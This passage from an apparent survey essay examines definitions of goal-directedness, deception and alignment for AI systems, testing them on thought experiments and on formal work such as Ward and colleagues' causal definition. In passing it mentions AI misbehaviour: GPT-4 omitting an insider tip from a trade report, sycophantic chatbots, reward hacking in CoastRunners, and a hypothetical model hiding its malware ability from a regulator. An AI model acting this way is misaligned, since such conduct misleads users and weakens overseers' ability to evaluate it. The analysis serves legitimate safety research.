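Here π is the system's actual policy, and π′ is one of the policies that we use to predict it. The sum covers all of the system's decisions D. For each decision, Pa_D is the information available to the system and |D| is the number of options. The first logarithm is higher when π′ gives a higher probability to what the system chose, and the second is the value the first would have if we guessed at random. E_π is the average over the system's behaviour. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

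The simplest example is a single choice between left and right, where right pays 1 and left pays 0. A policy that chooses right with probability q earns q on average, so there is one predicting policy for each q between 0 and 1. If the system actually chooses right with probability p, its score is the largest value of

p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q) + 1.

The best prediction is q = p. A system that chooses right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53 bits. Other systems score as follows:

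| How often the system chooses right | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues work through an equivalent case, in which a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. They use natural logarithms and get 0.19, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, or 1 bit.

In the last row of the table, a system that always makes the worse choice is as goal-directed towards the payoff as one that always makes the better choice. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the measure depends on how likely the system's performance is to be an accident, and a system is unlikely to choose the worse option every time by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this result could give a negative score to systems that do worse than random.

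They prove that doubling every payoff doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. They also prove that the highest possible score grows with the number of decisions, which makes it hard to compare different systems. A system that makes 100 separate choices like the one above, and chooses right only 60% of the time, scores about 2.9 bits. A mouse that makes one choice perfectly scores only 1 bit. We have more evidence that the first system isn't choosing at random, but it isn't obviously more goal-directed.

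MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a program has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. In one experiment, they made the program choose at random more and more often, and its score on the measure fell towards 0, as expected. In the other, the program always acted optimally, but they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. Its score on the measure fell here too, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the program is trying to reach the goal.

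The researchers then searched for the goal that best predicted the program's behaviour, instead of using the one they had set, and this time the score stayed high. The program received the same reward for every goal square but always headed for the nearest ones. The goal that best predicted its behaviour was therefore to reach those squares in particular, which was narrower than the goal the researchers had set.

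The measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. If we let a system's goal concern its own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because we can say that its goal is to do whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. The score can also be misleadingly low if a system has a goal nobody thought to include. Because the measure covers only the situations a system actually encounters, two programs with almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might help, because a system's true goals should still predict its behaviour when the situation changes.

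### Counterexamples with mice and a stone

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They use several variations on the story of the mouse and the cheese to show this:

- There is no cheese in the grid, so every way of behaving is equally good at obtaining it.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its random behaviour and its optimal behaviour are the same.
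- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

In each case, random behaviour is also optimal behaviour, and Rajcic and Søgaard worry that any behaviour will count under the measure as directed at the goal. They grant that the theorem about goals a system can't affect may already deal with the stone case, and say that the black hole case depends on how we formalise it.

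The formula gives a score of 0 in all three cases. If every choice has the same payoff, only one average utility is possible, and the most random policy that achieves it chooses every option with equal probability. This policy predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing does. The stone has only one option, so there is nothing to predict, and log(1/|D|) is log 1, which is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that a mouse without cheese scores 0, but they object that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true only in the sense that none of the behaviours is goal-directed.

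The case without cheese does reveal a weakness, though. If somebody secretly removed the cheese and a hungry mouse spent an hour searching every corner of the grid, most people would say the mouse was trying to find cheese. Its score for obtaining cheese would still be 0, because nothing it does affects whether it gets any. Rajcic and Søgaard argue more generally that a measure should distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. They mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that may help. It first estimates what a system is capable of, then compares its behaviour with the best it could do given those capabilities.

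Two of their other problems are harder to answer. The first is how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. If two goals lead to the same choices in every situation we observe, behaviour gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. The program that headed for the nearest squares is an example. We can often find a new situation where the two goals lead to different choices, such as one where the only food is bread. But there are always more goals to distinguish, so no finite number of experiments can rule out every alternative.

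The second problem arises when there is more than one agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that compete for the same cheese and can see each other move. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each mouse should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too long to finish as the number of possible decisions grows. We could hold one mouse's behaviour fixed and measure the other's, but the result would apply only until the first mouse changed its strategy. This is a serious problem for applying the measure to AI systems that deal with people and with each other, though it isn't a counterexample in the usual sense, since a quantity may exist even if we can't compute it.

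Another approach, which might avoid these problems, is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because there are too many ways to implement the same goal. They admit that their programs may instead have been unsuited to the problem, which seems at least as likely. A network's weights determine how it responds to every input, so if networks trained on the two tasks respond differently, the difference must be in their weights somewhere.

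A measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system, which depends partly on the system itself. The same model fits a mouse that always runs to the cheese better than one that wanders at random, because the two mice behave differently. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure reveals only the model's fit, not a property of the system, but their examples show only that a score means little unless we know which goals and variables went into the calculation.

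### Minimum criteria and graded profiles

People who write benchmarks or policies for AI agents need a definition that they can apply without building a causal model. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that researchers at the same conference used "agent" both for language models that work together on medical decisions and for programs that learn to play hide and seek. Bent proposes three minimum criteria:

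- The system's actions change its environment in a lasting way that an observer can measure.
- The system pursues goals through planning in several steps, and adapts its goals to the environment instead of having a fixed target.
- The system keeps a record of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next, and uses it to make decisions.

A thermostat meets the first criterion, but it fails the second because it has a fixed target and doesn't plan. Kenton and colleagues' mouse also fails the second, because it makes only one choice and so has nothing to plan. The causal definition therefore counts the mouse, a very simple case, as an agent, while Bent's criteria don't. Read literally, the requirement that goals adapt would even exclude a program that plays the board game Go and only ever tries to win, although it may plan many moves ahead.

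Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give such a program, AlphaGo, as an example of an AI agent. They describe each system with an "agentic profile" rather than setting a minimum. The profile gives the system's level on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much it can affect the world), goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale starts with systems that can act only as the person in charge dictates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use levels because regulators who apply the same standards to very different agents will burden harmless ones unnecessarily and supervise dangerous ones too little.

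A profile contains information that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. A self-driving car can act for long periods without instructions but only drives, while ChatGPT-3.5 could write about almost anything but did nothing until someone typed a message. Each is higher on a different scale, so neither is simply more of an agent than the other.

However, regulators who use profiles still need a minimum. A regulator with a rule for agents has to decide which profiles it covers, and will then have a necessary and sufficient condition, just as psychiatrists have one once they choose how many criteria a patient must meet. Profiles do let regulators choose different cut-offs for different rules. A rule about supervision might depend on a system's autonomy, and a rule about testing on its generality. Bent combines a minimum with a profile, by placing systems that meet the minimum criteria on scales for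 learning, autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with their environment and coherence over time.

Fourie's typology instead classifies agents along three dimensions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Of the eight possible combinations, Fourie calls three conventional, three contested and two controversial. The conventional types include the corporation, which is a collective, legal, non-human agent because it can own property and make contracts in its own name. The controversial types are individual non-human agents, either legal or moral, and an AI system would belong to these.

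None of these dimensions comes in degrees or measures what a system can do. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A court could recognise this ability in a system with very simple goals, or deny it to one with very complex goals. A system could therefore score high on every measure of goal-directedness and not be a legal agent, without the two definitions contradicting each other.

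### What theorems about agency prove

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision, goal and agent in a system, given five assumptions. Two of these are that agents always make the best choice available to them, and that only agents' decisions respond to changes in the way the procedure tests for. The theorem can't be evidence that whatever adapts in this way is an agent, because that is one of its assumptions. It is useful to someone who already accepts the assumptions and wants to find the agents in a complicated system.

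Kenton and colleagues also discuss a case where one of their assumptions is false. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure classifies them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to change the procedure to distinguish the two. They could recognise the mistake only because they already believed, on other grounds, that a person and a robot are two agents.

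A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows how two exact definitions can give different results. Suppose that once we know the value of an intermediate variable, knowing a system's decisions doesn't help us predict some target. Then, according to the theorem, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. They infer that an agent with goals for next week must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow.

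If the mouse on the ice always chooses right, it scores 1 bit for the cheese. It also scores 1 bit for its position, which is an intermediate variable of the kind the theorem describes. According to Kenton and colleagues' procedure, however, the cheese is the mouse's goal and its position is only a means. Both results are correct because they are about different defined terms. Kenton and colleagues' definition seems closer to the ordinary idea of a goal in this case, since a mouse that wants cheese doesn't also want to be on the right for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the problem and call such intermediate variables "pseudo-terminal goals".

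A theorem about a defined term applies to the ordinary word only if the two agree in the relevant cases, and the proof can't establish that they do. As Maher argued about confirmation, agreement in other cases gives us some reason to expect it in a new one. We can also use theorems to find cases where the two disagree. For example, a theorem shows that a system which always makes the worst choice gets the highest score, which isn't obvious from the formula. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to change the definition.

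This limits what a developer could show by measuring an AI system. Suppose the system scores 0 for every goal on a list of dangerous ones, such as gaining access to money or computers. If the calculations are correct, its behaviour in the situations tested gives no evidence that it pursues those goals. But it might pursue a goal that isn't on the list, or behave differently in other situations. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may be goal-directed even when there is no evidence that it is.

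## Proposed definitions of deception, tested on cases

Whether an AI system pursues goals also affects whether it can deceive, because philosophers usually define deception in terms of intention. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

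The intention requirement is meant to fix a simpler dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", which isn't sufficient. For example, Steffi tells Paul there is a talk on Lewis and the Christians on Friday. She means David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. She has caused him to believe something false, but many philosophers would say she misled him without deceiving him. Others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, think people can deceive without meaning to. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes another philosopher who agrees with them.

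### Deceiving and lying

On the traditional definition of lying, a person lies if she tells someone something she believes to be false, intending them to believe it. Lying therefore requires a statement. A person can deceive without making one, as in Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

Deceiving someone requires causing them to have a false belief, but lying to them doesn't. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner, Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins, so he says Gris is in the cemetery. By chance Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied, but he didn't deceive the guards about where Gris was.

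The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that a liar need not intend to deceive. His example is a student who cheated but tells a dean that he didn't. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes him, because he knows the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson thinks this is a lie because the student guarantees the truth of what he says. In *Lying and Deception*, Carson considers the reply that the traditional definition, which requires an intention to deceive, might still capture the kind of lie that mainly interests philosophers. His definitions of deception do require that intention.

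### Misleading truths, silence and failed attempts

John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived John without saying anything false.

The case shows that deception doesn't require a false statement. The traditional definition doesn't mention statements, so it doesn't need to change. But Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in their research survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, that some definitions do require a false statement. They call this view "semantic deception" and reject it partly because it leaves out other ways of misleading people.

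Silence is more of a problem for the traditional definition, which seems to require a new false belief. Carson adds "or persist in believing", which covers someone who acts to maintain a false belief. But a parent who says nothing to a child who believes in Santa Claus only lets the belief continue. To include such cases, Chisholm and Feehan count allowing a false belief, as well as causing one, as deception.

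They also count it as deception to prevent someone from gaining a true belief, as when one person hides a newspaper so that another won't read about a distant earthquake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves the victim ignorant rather than mistaken. Having no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from thinking it is Riga. If the objection is right, the broader definition isn't sufficient, but we can still count the parent's silence as deception and leave out the hidden newspaper.

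The distinction matters for the report in which GPT-4 left out the insider tip. A real manager who read it would probably have formed a false belief, because people expect a report on a trade to mention the main reason for it. If the manager had merely remained ignorant of the tip, the report would be less clearly deceptive.

Failed attempts test whether deception requires a false belief. Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework, and Nicole doesn't believe her. Sophie has lied, but "deceive", like "persuade", implies success. The usual answer is that Sophie tried to deceive Nicole. We can define trying to deceive separately, by keeping the intention to cause a false belief and dropping the requirement that the person comes to hold it.

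Safety researchers need this second definition. If a monitor catches every false report a model makes, nobody forms a false belief, but the developer would still want to know that the model tried to deceive. An attempt is harder to define if we have removed intention from the definition of deception. We would have to define it as something like "behaviour that would usually produce false beliefs".

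Another proposed change to the definition concerns what the deceiver must believe. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he seems to have deceived her, although he didn't believe it was dangerous. Carson therefore considers a version that requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true, rather than that he believe it is false. This version would be easier to apply to a language model, which may have no settled view of whether a claim is true.

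In one case, Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain. This meets the traditional definition, but it isn't deception. Mahon therefore requires the deceiver to cause the belief by producing evidence, for example by writing a book that claims to prove vampires exist.

### Camouflage and expected bluffs

A moth that looks like bark can escape a bird without intending anything. People who call this deception don't treat intention as necessary. Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that the word "deception" is only a metaphor here.

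Biologists who study animal signals use a different definition, which Chen and colleagues start from. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the signaller, on the false assumption that the signal indicates some condition. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes fits this definition well, since birds leave it alone as though it could sting. The moth fits less well, because it survives when the bird notices no signal. The bird may simply not know the moth is there.

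Poker raises a different problem, because players expect each other to bluff, and a bluff can succeed without causing a false belief. Suppose a player bets $100 into a $100 pot. Her opponent can fold, or pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If one in three of her bets is a bluff, calling earns him nothing on average, since 1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = 0. He may know all this, correctly believe there is a two-thirds chance that her hand is strong, and fold when she is in fact bluffing.

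Someone who calls this deception must therefore deny that a false belief is necessary. If he does come to believe that her hand is strong, the traditional definition counts the bluff as deception. People who think expected bluffs are part of the game rather than deception will say that the definition isn't sufficient.

Some definitions of lying suggest that we could repair the definition of deception by requiring a deceiver to betray someone's trust. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that one can't lie to somebody who has agreed to hear untruths. Carson describes two hardened negotiators who each expect the other to misstate his highest price. He concludes that they aren't lying, because neither guarantees the truth of what he says.

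This would exclude the bluff, but also some clear cases of deception. Pavel knows that Trofim distrusts him, so he says truthfully that he is going to Pinsk, hoping Trofim will conclude that he is going to Minsk. If this works, Pavel has deceived Trofim even though Trofim doesn't trust him.

### Ward and colleagues' causal definition

Researchers who want to train AI systems not to deceive need a definition that a computer can check. Francis Ward and colleagues proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), drawing on Mahon and Carson. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it as follows. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

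1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. If it would act the same either way, we can't identify its belief.

An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test this, we suppose the outcome will happen anyway. If the agent would then be at least as happy with the other policy, it chose the first policy to bring the outcome about.

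*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a simple war game. S is strong with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows which, but T doesn't. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

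Suppose T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S that retreats gets 1 point, but a weak S that defends gets 2, so S does best to defend every time. T can't improve on its policy either, because nine out of ten defenders are strong. We can compare S's policy with the honest one by calculating its average score:

| S's policy | T attacks if S retreats | T never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
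| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Now consider a game in which S is weak and defends. Let φ be "S is strong", which is false.

- T doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it had observed that S was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. T therefore believes φ.
- If T were never going to attack, S would prefer the honest policy, which would earn 3.0 instead of 2.9. S therefore always defends in order to prevent an attack, and intentionally causes T's decision.
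- S defends whether it is strong or weak. Since its behaviour doesn't depend on φ, it doesn't believe φ in the required sense.

All three conditions hold, so S deceives T. (For the last condition, Sahbane and colleagues check that S doesn't believe it is weak. This appears to be a slip, since φ says that S is strong.) If the last condition instead required S to believe that φ was false, this bluff wouldn't count, because S's behaviour doesn't reveal a belief either way.

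T may also correctly estimate a 90% chance that S is strong and still count as having a false belief because of how it acts. The definition also attributes a false belief to the poker player who folds, so it counts the expected bluff as deception.

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train programs. Their "shield" checks each policy in every possible state of the game and rejects it if it is deceptive. They compared this with an older method, which removes S's influence on T during training. Both methods produced the honest policy in the war game.

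In a second game, T must guess a number that only S can see. S usually gains when T guesses correctly, but one time in ten it can gain more by making T guess wrong. With the older method, S learned nothing useful, because it could score only by influencing T. With the shield, S learned to report the number truthfully every time. The definition therefore helped to separate deceiving T from informing it. Both games were very small, though, and T's strategy was fixed.

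The three conditions don't seem to be sufficient. Suppose a shopkeeper puts up a truthful sign that says umbrellas are half price, and a passer-by buys one because he wrongly thinks it will rain. The shopkeeper doesn't believe it will rain and doesn't know that the customer does. He put up the sign to sell umbrellas, so he intentionally caused the customer's decision. All three conditions hold, but the shopkeeper hasn't deceived anyone about the weather. We could exclude this case by also requiring that the customer would have lacked the false belief, or lost it, if the shopkeeper had acted differently.

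The conditions may not be necessary either, since people can form false beliefs that never affect what they do. If a man lies about his childhood to a stranger on a train, the stranger may believe him and never act on the false belief.

The definition is also hard to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that these models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend much more on context. A researcher might try to find out what a model believes by changing the prompt and seeing how the model responds. But it is hard to tell whether the new prompt changed the model's beliefs, led it to play a role, or gave it a reason to mislead her.

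### Definitions that drop intention

Functional definitions avoid this difficulty by defining deception in terms of how a system's behaviour affects other people's beliefs. Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. They defend this definition as suited to studying the risks of AI systems that learn to deceive, because they think the most relevant distinction for that purpose is whether a speaker aims at the truth or at something else.

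Park and colleagues add that their conclusions don't depend on settling most disagreements about AI minds. Some critics say that language models only play roles and don't believe their own statements. Park and colleagues reply that, even if so, models can learn to play deceptive roles, which can still do harm.

Chen and colleagues propose a more detailed definition. A signaller sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

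- the action benefits the signaller, or could benefit it;
- the action is a reasonable response to the receiver's belief;
- the receiver's belief doesn't match the signaller's.

The main advantage of functional definitions is that they cover sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whether or not the users are right. A chatbot may do this without planning to mislead anyone, because its training rewarded answers that people liked. The traditional definition doesn't count this as deception unless the chatbot intends to mislead. Park and colleagues consider it a clear example, because it produces false beliefs in pursuit of approval. Strictly, their definition should also include maintaining false beliefs, as Carson's does, since a sycophantic chatbot often agrees with what the user already thought.

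Park and colleagues' definition also covers cases that look like honest mistakes. Language models learn from human writing and repeat its errors, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the model is imitating text and not pursuing the truth. But a child who repeats the claim after hearing it from his grandmother isn't deceiving anyone.

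A still broader definition, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), covers any outputs that reliably mislead others, explicitly including errors that arise because a system's model of the world is wrong. A medical program that consistently misreads one kind of scan would therefore be deceptive, even if it only reported what it found.

Chen and colleagues' definition excludes the medical program if its users end up believing what it believes. But the definition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, not with the facts, so it implies that Ibbieta deceived the guards about where Gris was. They believed that Gris was in the cemetery, which Ibbieta didn't believe. They acted reasonably on that belief, and Ibbieta benefited because they released him. This result is odd because the guards' belief was true. Chen and colleagues may not have wanted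 it, since elsewhere in the survey they describe deception as producing false beliefs. It is also unclear how a definition that is supposed to work without mental states can refer to the signaller's belief.

They distinguish deception from error more carefully when they discuss hallucination, in which a model makes things up. A model that invents a reference because it can't look one up has made an error, even if the user is impressed. They call false information deception only if it becomes more likely when it brings a benefit, recurs reliably in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver does. A model that repeats a myth about knuckles regardless of how its readers react would not meet the first condition.

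One of Chen and colleagues' own examples, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, is more doubtful. A program learned to circle, collecting points, and never finished the race. They suggest that the program was in effect sending signals to the reward function. But a reward function only adds up points, so it is hard to see what false belief it could have had.

### Verdicts on the cases

The table compares the three definitions. It assumes that John, the child and the chatbot's user all end up with false beliefs.

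| Case | Traditional definition | Ward and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's true but misleading answer | Yes | Yes, if it affects what John does | Only as part of a pattern |
| A parent's silence about Santa Claus | Only if allowing a belief is enough | Yes, if the parent is silent to affect what the child does | Only as part of a pattern |
| Sophie's failed lie | No | No | No |
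| A moth that looks like bark | No | Not the moth by itself | Yes, if the bird forms a false belief and survival counts as a pursuit |
| A poker bluff both players expect | Only if the opponent forms a false belief | Yes, if the opponent folds | Yes |
| A chatbot's sycophantic agreement | Only if the chatbot intends it | Yes, if it agrees to win approval and doesn't act as though the claim is true | Yes |
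| A model's repetition of a common myth | No | No, if it would repeat the myth whatever readers did | Yes |

The moth's verdict in the middle column is qualified for the same reason as the thermostat's. The moth can't change its colour when birds' eyesight improves, but natural selection can change the colour of later moths. Ward and colleagues' approach relies on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, and the moth together with natural selection might meet that definition.

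Some of the conditions in the table can be tested empirically. For example, we could test whether a chatbot still agrees with users when agreement is not rewarded, or whether it gives a different answer to users with the opposite opinion. Experiments on language models have begun to examine the causes of such behavior.

Two researchers might accept that a chatbot agrees with users because its training rewarded approval, that users are worse informed as a result, and that the chatbot never represented a plan to mislead anyone. They might still disagree about whether to call this deception, because they may be defining the word for different purposes, as chemists do with "acid".

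### Blame, prediction and harm

It is hard to leave intention out of a definition of deception used to assign blame. Mary and Steffi both left someone with a false belief, but we blame Mary more because she meant to. Blame also depends on trust, which is why people rarely resent a bluff at poker.

But even a definition designed for assigning blame can't determine which deceptions are wrong. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) imagine researchers finding three mechanisms inside a model. The first hides the model's ability to write malware when a regulator is testing the model. The second withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with severe chest pain and tells them to get emergency care.

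Williams and colleagues worry that standard methods might label all three "deceptive" because each conceals information, even though developers should remove only the first. Mahon's distinction between error and ignorance helps separate them. The regulator forms a false belief about what the model can do, while someone who asks for an address just doesn't learn it. The distinction won't settle every case, because keeping a person ignorant can also do serious harm.

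To predict what a system will do next, we need to know what caused its behaviour. Shkolnikov points out that when a person uses a model to write propaganda, the aim to deceive is the person's, unless the model itself selects misleading text for its effect. The same model may be honest with its next user. The causal definition is more useful for prediction than a functional one, because it depends on whether the system would behave differently if its words had different effects.

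Williams and colleagues make a similar point about researchers who hope to detect deception by examining a model's internal states. If deception were defined only by its effect on users, those states wouldn't be part of what made the model deceptive. Researchers who look for a mismatch between what a model believes and what it says are relying on a definition that also refers to the model's beliefs.

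If a definition of deception is meant to prevent harm, there is a strong case for leaving out intention, which consumer law often doesn't require either. A user who takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice is in the same danger whether or not the chatbot meant to mislead her. But she is also in the same danger if the chatbot was honestly mistaken, so someone who cares only about harm has no obvious reason to distinguish deception from error.

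Chen and colleagues include benefit to the system in their definition because they think errors and deception have different remedies. They recommend better data and calibration for errors, and adversarial testing and causal analysis for deception. If they are right, the condition belongs in the definition because it helps predict which remedy will work. A regulator who found that the same remedies worked for both could drop the condition.

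### When the verdicts are in dispute

Ward and colleagues would presumably agree that the shopkeeper didn't deceive anyone about the weather, and Chen and colleagues might agree that the guards in Sartre's story had a true belief about where Gris was. Such cases give both groups a reason to revise their conditions, whatever they want the definition for.

Steffi's remark about the talk is different. Chisholm and Feehan can accept that she deceived Paul, and philosophers who require intention can say that she only misled him. Each side's definition is consistent and gets the case right by that side's standards. Surveys could show only which verdict ordinary speakers prefer.

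Similarly, if Park and colleagues exclude the expected bluff, they need a condition about trust or consent, which might also exclude harmful deception of people who were already suspicious. If they include it, their proposal for regulation still covers Pluribus. They could also keep the definition but limit the proposal to systems that deceive people outside games those people have agreed to play.

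## Proposed definitions of alignment, tested on cases

Calling an AI system "aligned" without saying what it is aligned with is like calling a street "parallel" without saying what it is parallel to. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) therefore ask two questions about any definition of AI alignment: what has to agree, and what does it have to agree with?

Other details matter too. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks for whom a system is aligned and to what degree. We also need to know which situations the claim covers, because a system may behave well where its developers tested it and badly elsewhere. (Training a language model to misbehave on one narrow task, for example, can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment.) A complete claim therefore has five blanks:

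*x* is aligned with *y*, for the people *p*, in the situations *S*, to the degree *d*.

Suppose an airline tells its chatbot to mention refunds only when a passenger asks, and the chatbot obeys. Its replies (x) agree with the instructions (y) of the airline (p), but not with the passengers' interests. It may obey in ordinary conversations but not when a passenger tries to trick it, so its alignment depends on S. If it disobeys once in 100,000 conversations, the airline may be satisfied with d, but ten million conversations a day would still produce 100 failures.

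A word can have necessary and sufficient conditions even if it has blanks to fill in. "Taller" needs a second person for comparison, but one person is taller than another if and only if her height is greater. The schema isn't yet a definition, though, because it still contains the word "aligned". To define alignment, we would also have to specify what the agreement consists of.

A definition of misalignment can fail if it leaves unclear whose intentions count. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines a model as misaligned when its goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what its "developers and/or deployers" intended. Suppose a developer intends a model to refuse medical questions, but a hospital that deploys it intends it to answer them. Whatever the model aims to do with a medical question, its goal deviates from what at least one of them intended. If deviating from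 either intention is enough for misalignment, no model could be aligned in that hospital.

### Trying to do what someone wants

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's influential definition concerns a system's motives. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

He compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying her hardest. She may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. Learning more about H would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

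Christiano's main example is an assistant who buys apples for H because she thinks H likes apples, when H really prefers oranges. Whether she is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how we read the phrase. On the *de re* reading, it refers to the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, and she isn't trying to get those. On the *de dicto* reading, which Christiano intends, it means having the aim "do what H wants", whatever that turns out to be, and she does have that aim.

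Many definitions count mistakes as misalignment. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, counts a system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. One of its examples is a model that misses the context and tells someone to walk to a car wash instead of driving. A model that gives this advice may be perfectly aligned by Christiano's definition, but not very capable.

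Christiano grants that a broader definition would be defensible. He prefers his own because broader ones include problems that he thinks are less urgent and need different techniques. So he includes motives and leaves out knowledge because of what he wants researchers to work on. But he also expects the definition to correspond to a more precise concept that "cleaves reality at the joints", so he seems to hope for a natural kind as well as a useful category.

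He calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what an AI system is trying to do. We can't infer this directly from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to have as many descendants as possible.

Borderline cases are easy to construct. Suppose a shopping program uses a fixed formula to estimate what H wants, then buys whatever scores highest. The formula usually works, but it can't take into account that H objects to goods made by children. We could describe the program as trying to do what H wants and making a mistake, or as trying to maximise the formula, which is slightly different. The program is aligned under Christiano's definition if we use the first description but not if we use the second, and its behaviour fits both.

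In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said that a system is misaligned if it is *not* trying to do what we want. Read literally, this makes a pocket calculator misaligned, since it isn't trying to do anything. He had noted in 2018 that it becomes hard to talk about alignment when a system has very low capabilities. The natural fix is to apply "aligned" and "misaligned" only to systems that try to do things, but then we have to decide whether a thermostat is an agent before we can say whether it is misaligned.

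### Five targets for one request

Christiano's alignment target is "what H wants", which he considers even more problematic than "trying". According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divided the possible targets in 2020 into instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.

These can all differ in a single case, such as when a student pastes an essay into a writing assistant an hour before the deadline and types "fix this".

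- His instruction is to fix the essay, which hardly settles what to change.
- His intention is for the assistant to correct the grammar.
- His preference, if the assistant offered, would be for it to rewrite the whole essay.
- His interest is in learning to write, so it would be better for him if the assistant pointed out the mistakes and let him correct them.
- His values include the belief that students should hand in their own work.

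No assistant can satisfy all of these. If it rewrites the essay, it is aligned with his preferences but misaligned with his interests, and there is no further fact about whether it is aligned independently of a target. Which target a writing assistant *should* have is a question about education and what students are entitled to decide for themselves.

### Three ideals that can conflict

Researchers also disagree about x, the thing that has to be aligned. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals that are all called "alignment".

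*Task reliability* concerns how well a system does what its developers or users want. A system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. This is a strict standard, since a chess program would be misaligned whenever it missed the best move.

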